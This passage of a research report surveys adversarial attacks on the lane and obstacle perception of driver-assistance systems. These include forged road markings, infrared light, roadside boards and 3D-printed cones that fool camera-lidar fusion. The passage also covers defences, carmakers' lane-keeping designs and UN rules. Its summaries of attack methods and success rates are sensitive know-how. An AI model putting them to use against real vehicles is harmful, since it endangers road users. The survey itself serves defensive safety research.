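The network design may explain why good lidar data did not prevent the errors. Lou and colleagues trace the bias partly to the decoder, where the query for a bending boundary exchanges information with the query for the straight boundary opposite. TwinIR exploited the same weakness with infrared light. In a fused network, this exchange happens after the network has merged the sensor data, so it can still straighten a boundary that the lidar recorded correctly. *ReSMap* makes the related criticism that earlier designs that estimate each sensor's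 reliability use the estimate when fusing features but don't pass it to the decoder.

The light affected the lens and the board stood beside the road, so neither forged a marking on the road surface. The simulated board was also slightly unrealistic, because a real one would return lidar points and the edited frames had none there. Lidar could have more difficulty with paint than with the road boundaries in this test, many of which are raised curbs or barriers.

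The physical tests did not include fusion, so all the results with lidar come from edited recordings. Lou and colleagues drove a car with six cameras, running MapTR, through eight asymmetric scenes on closed roads. The network drew a turn as straight in all eight scenes with the light, in seven with the board, and in one with neither. It was harder to make a turn appear early, which the light did three times and the board twice.

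The effect was larger in VAD, a camera network that also plans the car's path. The average error of its planned path over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 m to about 3.7 m under every disturbance. Systems that go straight from images to a path, as openpilot now does, may be at least as exposed as those that draw a map first.

### Object detectors that fuse two sensors

There is more evidence on networks that detect cars and other obstacles. The experiments did not involve lanes, but the networks combine their sensors in similar ways.

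In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) digitally placed an object on the roofs of cars in KITTI recordings to stop networks from detecting the cars. They could change the object's shape, which affects both sensors, and its colours, which affect only the camera. For comparison, they also used a plain grey ball. They tested a fused network, EPNet, and a cascaded one, in which a camera network picks out regions of the image and a lidar network searches only those regions. The table shows the share of cars detected without the object that the networks missed with it.

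| Object on the roof | Cascaded network | Fused network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey ball | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Designed to mislead the lidar branch | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Designed to mislead the camera branch | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Designed to mislead both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

Changing the object's shape hid only 0.5 percentage points more cars from the fused network than the plain ball did, while changing its colour hid 43 points more. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that the image features protected the network against the lidar attack. The same features also made it vulnerable to changes in colour. An earlier attack on PointRCNN, a similar network that uses only lidar, had hidden 32.3% of cars. That attack used a different object, so its result is only roughly comparable with 63.2%.

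The cascaded network's lidar stage is a separate network, but the camera determines where it searches. A lane detection system that searched the lidar data only near the camera's lines would have the same flaw. If a forged marking moved the search area, the system would miss the real lines.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked object detectors that fuse camera and lidar. It targeted only the camera, the less important sensor, because the lidar supplies most of the information needed to locate objects. A patch attached to a vehicle still stopped a network from detecting the vehicle. The camera probably contributes more to lane detection, so this result gives little reason to expect fusion to stop a forged marking.

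### Camera and radar

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, 2026) compared disturbances to each sensor more systematically. They tested five networks that fuse a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They applied eight disturbances to the front camera images, mostly kinds of blur, and three to the radar data: false distances, missing points and extra points.

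The two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, each lost about 25% of their average precision under the strongest vertical blur. The largest radar disturbance, which added distance errors of up to 200% to the points, reduced average precision by 4% for RADIANT and 8% for CRN. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced it by about 3% for both. Relative losses are a fairer comparison than raw scores because the undisturbed scores differ between the camera and radar tests.

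The gap was larger for distance estimation. In one network, the mildest vertical blur raised the average error by 251%, while the worst radar disturbance raised it by 13%.

These networks resist radar attacks mainly because the radar has little influence on them. Zhou and colleagues explain that the object detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The detectors also give less weight to radar points with low confidence, and some fall back almost entirely on the camera when radar support is weak. This filters out false radar points, but also radar evidence that contradicts the camera. A lane network built this way would discard guardrail echoes that don't fit a forged lane, much as the 10% rule in the Swedish barrier model bends the barrier towards the camera's lane.

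Unlike a forged marking, blur destroys information without adding a clear false line. The study therefore shows how much the networks depend on a good camera image, but not how they would respond to a convincing false one.

### Attacks through the lidar, or through both

Not every fused network depends mainly on its camera. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, added false lidar points above cars in KITTI recordings and left the images unchanged. With enough added points, MVX-Net, another fused object detector, failed to detect 99 of 100 cars. The attack placed individual points more freely than a solid object on a roof could, which may partly explain why it succeeded where the lidar-only attack on EPNet failed. The points were simulated, although the researchers used only those that a real laser attack could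 produce.

Together, the two studies show that engineers can't tell which sensor a fusion network depends on without testing it, and that they probably need to test it again after retraining.

A physical object can also mislead both sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of ordinary roadside objects, such as a traffic cone, so that neither branch of a fused system detected them. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases against the obstacle detection of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. A lidar mounted on a car failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a small-scale test with a camera and a lidar, neither detected the object at 85–90% of the positions. In simulation, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

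These systems had separate camera and lidar networks and combined their results with fixed rules, but this separation did not help when one object corrupted both outputs. The equivalent for lanes is retroreflective tape in the wrong place, which takes much less effort than the altered cone because it doesn't have to exploit a flaw in either network.

### No forged marking on a fused lane detector

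Khan, Islam and Hasan's *SoK*, a different review from the camera survey with the same label, covers 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025. Three of the studies tested attacks on lane detection, including the dirty-road and sticker attacks, and all three targeted only cameras. Seven tested attacks on fused systems, aimed at obstacle detection or the car's estimate of its own position. None tested a forged road marking on a fused lane detector.

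Sixteen of the 48 studies propose sensor fusion as a defence, but according to the review, they include no experiments showing that fusion would stop the particular attack.

A first experiment with shadows could be fairly easy. A shadow should leave the lidar data unchanged, so researchers could add one to the camera images of a recorded drive, keep the real lidar scans, and run the network with and without lidar. Lou and colleagues used this method, which is more realistic for a shadow than for a board. Tape and paint are harder to simulate because researchers would also have to change the lidar intensities. Researchers should measure the false line's sideways error in metres, not average precision.

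### Training with a sensor missing

Engineers can make a network less dependent on one sensor through modality dropout, which blanks out the camera or the lidar in some training examples so that the network learns to draw the map from the sensor that remains. In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined modality dropout with altered training data and a new fusion module. They tested the combination on 13 types of sensor fault and report that it significantly improved robustness while keeping accuracy high. The car needs no additional sensor, but training has to cover more cases.

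Modality dropout should reduce losses like the 42% in the removal test. It would also help against a light that blinds the camera, if the network or another monitor recognises that the image is unusable. It is less suited to a forged marking. During training, the camera is either correct or absent, so the network never has to resolve a conflict between a clear line in the image and a lidar scan without one.

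*ReSMap* adds stored satellite images as a further source in case the camera fails. The decoder collects separate updates from the camera, the satellite image and the fused grid, then combines them with learned weights. Stored images, like a fleet's old vehicle tracks, are unaffected by a newly forged marking but can be out of date after roadworks. A clean false line doesn't look like the camera failure that the design is meant to handle.

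### Training against attacks on one sensor

A more specific remedy is to add false lines to the training images while leaving the lidar data correct, so that the network trains on examples in which the camera evidence is strong but wrong. How much this can help depends on how often the lidar misses real paint.

Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, the false training images raise the share of bare squares in which the camera shows a line from 2% to 20%, and the other rates stay the same. The table gives the probability that a line is real when the camera shows it and the lidar doesn't. The second row assumes a better lidar that misses only 5% of real lines.

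| Lidar | Ordinary training | Training with false lines |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 50% of real lines | 96% | 71% |
| Misses 5% of real lines | 71% | 20% |

If the network reports every line with a probability above 50%, it rejects the false line in only one of the four cases, the one with both the additional training and a lidar that rarely misses paint. Even then, it would also reject the 5% of real lines that the lidar missed. With the weaker lidar, a network that rejected every line without lidar support would lose half of the real ones. On a wet road, where paint can disappear from lidar data, it could lose nearly all of them.

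Zhou and colleagues note that training on attacks also takes a lot of computation and that the trained network can still fail against new kinds of attack. They add that defences for automated driving have mostly protected networks with a single sensor, so there is little evidence on whether fused networks would learn to use the second sensor in this way.

The closest measured result comes from Lou and colleagues, who retrained the camera-only MapTR on 2,471 attack-free frames of asymmetric roads for ten more passes through the data. They chose these frames because only about a fifth of the original training data showed asymmetric roads. Retraining raised the score for road boundaries on undisturbed frames from 48.9% to 52.7%.

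| Outcome for MapTR | Disturbance | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable destination | Light | 44% | 33% |
| | Board | 44% | 41% |
| Unsafe path | Light | 26% | 21% |
| | Board | 17% | 18% |

Retraining clearly helped against the light but hardly helped against the board. Training on better examples of difficult roads can correct a bias, but it doesn't make a network resistant to a pattern designed to mislead it.

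### A separate output for each sensor

The remaining remedy is to restore the comparison between sensors that feature-level fusion removes. *BEVFusion* processes camera images without lidar input, so each sensor has its own grid before the two merge. Engineers could add a small decoder that produces a second lane estimate from the lidar grid alone. The car could still steer by the more accurate fused estimate and check it against the lidar estimate, using the gates and running totals described for separate estimates.

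The additional decoder must read the lidar grid before the fusion step. A "lidar lane" drawn from the combined grid would still reflect the camera's influence, so its agreement with the fused lane would prove little. Engineers should also keep the lidar branch separate in training. If they train both branches together only on the fused output, the lidar branch may learn to supply distances but not to detect paint.

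This check needs some extra computing time and a lidar good enough to find lanes by itself, which the sparse lidar behind the nuScenes data may not be. No study discussed here measured how well such a check works in a fused lane network. The closest measurements are LD³'s results, which came from estimates that were separate from the start. Zhou and colleagues recommend consistency checks between sensors and an estimate of each sensor's reliability for future work.

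Fixed rules would also make the check easier to verify. Cao and colleagues note that engineers can debug and interpret rule-based fusion more easily than a neural network and can build safety rules into it. They can calculate the limit in a rule such as "raise an alarm if the two lanes differ by more than 0.3 m for half a second" and test it on recorded drives. A fused network's weights contain no such limit, so engineers have to find its response to a forged marking by experiment.

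## Which cars on sale have lane evidence beyond the camera

Checking one lane estimate against another only helps a car that has both. As of late 2026, most cars with a lane-keeping system find the lane lines with a camera, and the extra evidence that carmakers mention most often is the vehicle ahead. Several say their cars steer by that vehicle only once the camera has lost the lines. This gives little protection against a forged marking, because the camera still has a line to follow.

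The sensors on a car don't show how it finds its lane. A radar that only measures the gap to the car in front provides no lane evidence, nor does a lidar used only to detect pedestrians. Owner's manuals are the most detailed public source on what carmakers claim. Carmakers write them for drivers, and partly to limit liability, so the manuals describe failures openly but are vague about software. They also don't establish whether anyone outside the company has tested the claims.

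### Steering by the vehicle ahead

Subaru's (2023) manual for its EyeSight driver-assistance system gives the fullest account. A stereo camera behind the windscreen detects lane markings, and vehicles in the same lane up to about 130 m ahead. The car steers at any speed up to about 145 km/h as long as the system detects the markings or a lead vehicle.

If the system has lost the markings and the lead vehicle changes lanes, the car steers to follow it. Subaru warns of this and adds that the lane departure alerts don't work in that state. The driver's only sign is that the lane indicator on the display stays dark. Subaru also warns that the car could hit a guardrail or a vehicle in the next lane in ordinary situations, such as when the vehicle ahead drifts, drives on the line or moves around a stopped car.

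According to Kia's *Lane Following Assist*, from the 2027 Telluride manual, the car steers by the two lane lines up to 120 mph (about 200 km/h). If it can't detect the lane, it steers by the vehicle ahead, but only up to 45 mph (about 75 km/h), so at motorway speeds a Kia that lost the lines would stop steering. Hyundai's *LFA Operation*, for the 2026 Palisade, gives a single limit of 120 mph for steering by "the vehicle ahead and/or both lane markings", and warns that steering may be limited without markings. In another manual, Hyundai's *Lane Following Assist (LFA)* entry names the front camera as the feature's sensor. If that is the only sensor, the car detects both the lines and the lead vehicle with the same camera.

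Mercedes-Benz also uses both lane markings and the vehicles ahead. According to *Active Steering Assist*, from a 2017 E-Class manual, the car can follow the vehicles in front even when the markings are not clearly visible. *Function of Active Steering Assist*, for the 2018 GLE, adds that the choice between them depends on speed. Mercedes-Benz explains elsewhere that when the system can't detect markings and vehicles properly, it stops steering and shows a flashing yellow symbol.

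According to Volvo's *Pilot Assist* entry for the V60, the steering monitors the direction of the vehicle ahead and the lane lines. If the system can't detect the lines, it suspends steering assistance until it can, and the steering wheel vibrates slightly. In one of Volvo's examples, a car travelling at 110 km/h gives no steering assistance because it can't detect the lines, even though it is following another vehicle.

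Volvo's *Pilot Assist* manual entry for another model, the S60, mentions the preceding car's speed instead of its direction. Speed doesn't indicate where the lane goes. The difference may be only a translation error, but it shows that a manual is limited evidence of how the software works.

Steering assistance in the 2025 Nissan Qashqai works only when the car clearly detects lane markers on both sides, and below 60 km/h it also requires a vehicle in front. In the 2025 Leaf, Nissan says, radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead while the camera monitors the markers. The Juke's steering assistance cancels if the camera can't detect the markers correctly for a period of time, which Nissan says can happen because of ruts in snow or reflections on a rainy day.

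### A fallback is not a check

These rules cover missing lines. Volvo and Nissan systems stop steering, while Subaru, Kia and Hyundai systems may keep steering behind another vehicle. A driver could reasonably prefer either approach.

If a forged marking makes the camera report a clear bend while the vehicle ahead drives straight, the Subaru and the Kia don't meet their condition for following that vehicle, because the camera has detected lines. The Volvo and the Nissan meet their conditions for steering by the lines. These manual entries don't describe what the software does when the lines and the lead vehicle disagree. It may compare the two, and Mercedes-Benz and Volvo describe using them together. But if the software averages them, the false line still pulls the car sideways, and if it works like the joint filter of Schön and colleagues, it may treat the lead vehicle as changing lanes.

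A light that blinds the camera is easier to handle. Subaru lists strong light from the front as a condition in which EyeSight may stop temporarily. The system also cancels steering, with two beeps, when it loses both the lead vehicle and the lane lines. The driver then has to take over, and the amount of warning depends on the light.

Some of the conditions for steering also serve as crude checks on the camera. Subaru starts lane centering only in lanes about 3 to 4.5 m wide. If a false line lay 0.9 m inside a true one, a 3.6 m lane would measure 2.7 m, and the feature would not start. The painted lines in the field test of the canopy shadows were 1.6 m apart, which is also outside the range. However, a false bend shifts both lines by the same amount and leaves the width at 3.6 m, so the width condition would not exclude it. Subaru also lists width only as a condition for starting, not among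 the conditions that cancel the steering. A sharp curve does cancel it, but a bend with a radius of 500 m is probably too gentle to count as sharp on a motorway.

The width also comes from the same camera as the lines, so it is not independent evidence.

Carmakers know that ordinary roads produce false lines by accident. Subaru mentions old markings, cracks, traces of roadworks, painted lines that are not lane lines, and guardrail shadows across the markings. Nissan warns that the camera may detect markers incorrectly near sharply contrasting objects such as shadows, snow and water. For the S-Class, Mercedes-Benz lists several unclear markings for one lane, and markings that change quickly at roadworks or junctions. In all these cases, as with a forged marking, the carmakers rely on the driver to correct the error.

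Mercedes-Benz and Subaru warn that the vehicle in front can hide the lane markings when it is close. Systems that can steer by that vehicle are therefore most likely to do so in dense traffic.

### Tesla and openpilot

Tesla is unusual in stating that road edges help to position the car. According to *Autosteer*, a section of Tesla's Model 3 manual, the steering feature detects lane markings, road edges and other vehicles. If it can't detect the markings, it may determine the lane from a vehicle the car is following. It usually aims for the middle of the lane, but may steer off centre if, for example, it detects guardrails.

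However, the car detects guardrails with the same cameras it uses to detect lane lines. Tesla's *About Self-Driving* lists cameras at the front, rear, left and right of the car. A light that blinds the front camera could hide both the rail and the lines. Tesla does not disclose whether a detected road edge can override a clear lane line or only shift the car within the marked lane.

Autosteer also works away from motorways. On a road without a centre divider, Tesla limits the set speed to 5 mph (10 km/h) above the speed limit but still lets the car steer. Such roads can have crossroads like the one in the Tesla sticker test. Subaru tells drivers to use lane centering only on expressways and similar roads.

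In September 2016, *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing* (Morris, 2016) reported that Tesla was moving toward radar. Tesla later removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, starting in 2021, and from the Model S and Model X, starting in 2022, according to a Tesla support page.

Car radar misses ordinary paint, so losing radar matters mainly for detecting guardrails and other vehicles, which a Tesla without it has to find with cameras.

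The open-source openpilot has gone furthest in removing lane lines from steering. In March 2021, comma.ai released the first version with an option to steer without instructions to stay between the lines. This option became the default in July 2022, and from then on no part of the steering used the positions of the lines. A separate optimiser still smoothed the network's predicted path. *openpilot 0.10* describes how comma.ai removed this optimiser from steering, first from the car and then from training. The network's output now starts at the car's current position and converges on the centre of the lane.

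Openpilot has no internal lane estimate to compare with a lidar's, so a check would have to compare its planned path with the lidar's lane. The car could raise an alarm if the path would take its wheels over a line that the lidar has located. The network may already use curbs, traffic and road texture, since it learned from how people drive. That could explain why openpilot fell back on a curb in the shadow study. But all of these cues pass through the same cameras and network, and nobody can directly read how much weight the network gives each one.

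According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai now trains its driving model in a learned simulator because a network trained in a hand-coded one learns to exploit flaws in the simulated images. Forged markings exploit the same tendency to rely on any cue that worked in training. A better simulator removes some false cues, but it doesn't give the car a second source of lane evidence.

The table sets out what the makers state.

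| System | Sensors named | Stated lane evidence | If the camera loses the lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autosteer (Model 3) | Cameras | Lines, road edges, vehicle ahead | May steer by the vehicle ahead | Tesla |
| openpilot 0.10 | Cameras | One network outputs the path; weight of each cue not disclosed | Keeps steering by the network's path | *openpilot 0.10* |
| Subaru EyeSight (2024) | Stereo camera | Lines, vehicle ahead | Steers by the vehicle ahead | Subaru |
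| Kia Lane Following Assist (2027 Telluride) | Not disclosed in the entry | Lines, vehicle ahead | Steers by the vehicle ahead up to 45 mph | Kia |
| Hyundai Lane Following Assist | Front camera | Lines, vehicle ahead | Steering may be limited | Hyundai, Hyundai |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Steering Assist | Camera | Lines, vehicles ahead | Can follow the vehicles ahead | Mercedes-Benz, Mercedes-Benz |
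| Volvo Pilot Assist | Camera and radar unit | Lines, direction of the vehicle ahead | Stops steering | Volvo, Volvo |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist (2025) | Camera, front radar | Lines on both sides | Stops steering | Nissan, Nissan |

The 2018 IIHS tests used older models and ordinary road markings, and the forged-marking experiments on complete cars tested Tesla's steering or openpilot's. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any system in the table uses the vehicle ahead or a guardrail to reject a clear false line.

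### Radar and lidar fitted for other purposes

Subaru describes the sensors it has added as detecting other road users rather than lanes. Some models have radars that detect vehicles close to the rear of the car. Subaru's *EyeSight* describes a more recent version with a front radar that extends the detection range, particularly for pedestrians and bicycles. That version can also detect boundaries such as grass and steer away from them, which is lane evidence, but Subaru does not say there which sensor detects the grass. Its American website, Subaru's *EyeSight Driver Assist Technology*, mentions a third camera on some models, also to detect pedestrians and cyclists.

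The same caution applies to lidar. Many cars sold in China carry one, including models from NIO and Li Auto and those that use Huawei's driver-assistance system. But XPeng left lidar out of its P7+ in late 2024 and the 2025 versions of its G6 and G9, which rely on cameras and radar. Volvo removed the roof lidar from its EX90 for the 2026 model year. The American maker Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add a lidar to its R2 from late 2026.

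Makers promote these lidars mainly for detecting obstacles, especially at night, and generally don't disclose how much the lidar contributes to the lane estimate. A network that takes in all the sensor data may still rely on the camera for the lane lines, and a buyer can't tell from the specification. The hardware is worth having anyway, because a maker could later add a separate lidar lane estimate through a software update, provided that the lidar resolves enough of the road.

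GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise offer hands-free steering in cars with cameras and radar but no lidar. Both work hands-free only on highways that the companies have mapped in advance. A new marking can't alter a stored lane-level map, but the map is lane evidence only if the software uses it to place the car in its lane, not just to decide where hands-free driving is allowed. Hyundai's *Highway Driving Assist malfunction and limitations* warns that the system may not work properly when the map and the road differ.

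Mobileye, which supplies cameras and driving software to many carmakers, has designed something close to an independent check. One channel uses only cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each is meant to be able to drive the car. SuperVision, the Mobileye system in some Chinese cars, relies mainly on cameras, and the company intends the radar and lidar channel for more automated vehicles. That channel would still need lidar returns from paint, or a map, to locate the lane.

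The case for extra lane evidence is strongest in conditionally automated systems, because the driver may look away from the road. Mercedes-Benz began selling one, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. It added a lidar, a rear-window camera, a wetness sensor and a stored three-dimensional map of the road to the usual equipment. In principle, the map and the lidar make a forged marking much less likely to go unnoticed. But in January 2026 Mercedes-Benz launched its refreshed flagship, the S-Class, without Drive Pilot. It offered a newer driver-assistance system instead, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road.

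### What the UN regulations require

Two UN regulations cover these systems, and neither requires lidar, radar or any other particular sensor. They govern type approval, the official clearance a model needs before sale, in countries including the EU states, the UK and Japan. China and the United States, where makers certify their own cars, do not apply them.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives for extended periods without driver commands. UNECE, the UN body that publishes the regulations, describes the activated system as being in primary control of the vehicle. The system must keep the car inside its lane without crossing a line. Its sensors must determine the road's shape and the lane markings across the car's own lane and the lane on each side. For a system limited to 60 km/h, they must reach at least 46 m ahead.

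Under the clause most relevant to forged markings, a "single perception malfunction without failure" should not lead to a hazard. This covers a sensor that works as designed but gives a wrong result, such as a camera that reports a painted false lane. The maker has to explain how its design prevents such a hazard and satisfy an approved testing body. The clause does not require two independent lane estimates, but a maker that uses only a camera would find it harder to comply. The conditionally automated cars that Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have sold all carried lidar.

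UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers driver assistance. The driver remains responsible, and much of the regulation is about keeping the driver engaged and monitoring how systems perform after sale. Makers must define a system's boundaries, the conditions beyond which it is not designed to assist, and these could include missing lane markings.

Regulators are still revising how such a system should treat the lane. According to *UN R171* (2026), on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a draft supplement of March 2026 would define "target lane" and change what a system must do at that lane's boundaries. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal for the responsible working group's May meeting that would define the target lane and specify how a system should detect its boundaries.

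A better rule on boundaries would help with worn and missing lines, but much less with forged ones, because the car can respond only to a boundary it detects. When the camera reports two clean lines a normal distance apart, nothing in its output indicates that the car has reached a boundary. To cover forged lines, a rule would have to require evidence from a source other than the camera, or a test with false markings.

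### Which one wins?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued against extra sensors in August 2025. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote in a post quoted by Teslarati. He said this ambiguity adds risk and that Tesla had switched off its radars to make its cars safer.

This is a serious objection for lane keeping, because a disagreement between two sources doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Harmless disagreements also far outnumber forgeries. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pair of sensors raises one false alarm every 1,000 km and a car meets one forged marking every 100 million km. The driver would get 100,000 false alarms for every real one. If the car braked hard each time, the check could easily cause more crashes than it prevented.

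The argument against a second sensor is much weaker if the car responds gently when the sensors disagree. It can alert the driver, slow slightly or refuse to steer further from the last agreed lane without deciding which sensor is right. Removing the second sensor doesn't fix the camera's errors, and the car then steers into the false lane with no disagreement to report. Whether the extra sensor is worthwhile depends on how often it raises an alarm and how the car responds, both of which engineers can measure and adjust.

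Tesla defends dropping radar by claiming that its Model 3 and Model Y without it matched or improved on the active safety of the radar-equipped versions, according to Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. Active safety covers functions such as emergency braking, so the claim has little bearing on whether the car can recognise a false lane. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep the radar, but he overruled them (Electrek, 2025). When Tesla removed radar input from its driving software in 2021, experts quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* saw fundamental hurdles for cameras alone, though they acknowledged that such systems were improving.

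Musk added that disagreements between sensors were why Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that this was untrue because Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo began carrying paying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its highway driving contradicts Musk's example, though it doesn't show that the extra sensors made that driving possible.

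Waymo, by contrast, holds for now that its mix of sensors is the safest way to run robotaxis at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard engineering, says in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) that lidar and radar matter for safety "under all conditions". Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov also criticised the camera-only approach in a talk in the summer of 2026, according to a report quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026). The same post says that Tesla's robotaxis have driven 380,000 miles, less than 0.2% of the distance Waymo had covered without a human driver by March, which implies more than 190 million miles for Waymo.

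The gap in experience is very large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lidar, because Waymo's cars also use detailed stored maps and work only in areas the company has prepared. Neither company's mileage includes a known number of forged markings, so it can't show how either company's cars would respond to one.

A robotaxi company can spread the price of its sensors over years of paid trips, while the buyer of a private car pays for them up front. Tesla can also put the same cameras in every car it sells and collect similar data from all of them. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's planned Cybercab as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. The cost argument against lidar has weakened. Sato and colleagues put an automotive lidar at $4,000 or more in 2021, and Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, planned to sell a model for under $200 in 2025. Carmakers still have to mount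 each unit, keep it clean, align it with the cameras and test the combined software.

Cameras have one coverage advantage, because painted lines are made to be seen and a camera can read them on any road, including an unmapped one. Lidar detects much less of the paint on a wet road, and a guardrail check needs a guardrail. These gaps are a reason not to depend on the second source for steering, but a much weaker reason to ignore it on a dry motorway with a barrier.

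For some makers, the cheapest way to add a check on the camera would need no new hardware. Volvo and Nissan already sell cars with a forward radar, the type of sensor that Lundquist and Schön used to follow guardrails on Swedish roads in 2009. In the 2025 Leaf, Nissan uses that radar only to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead.
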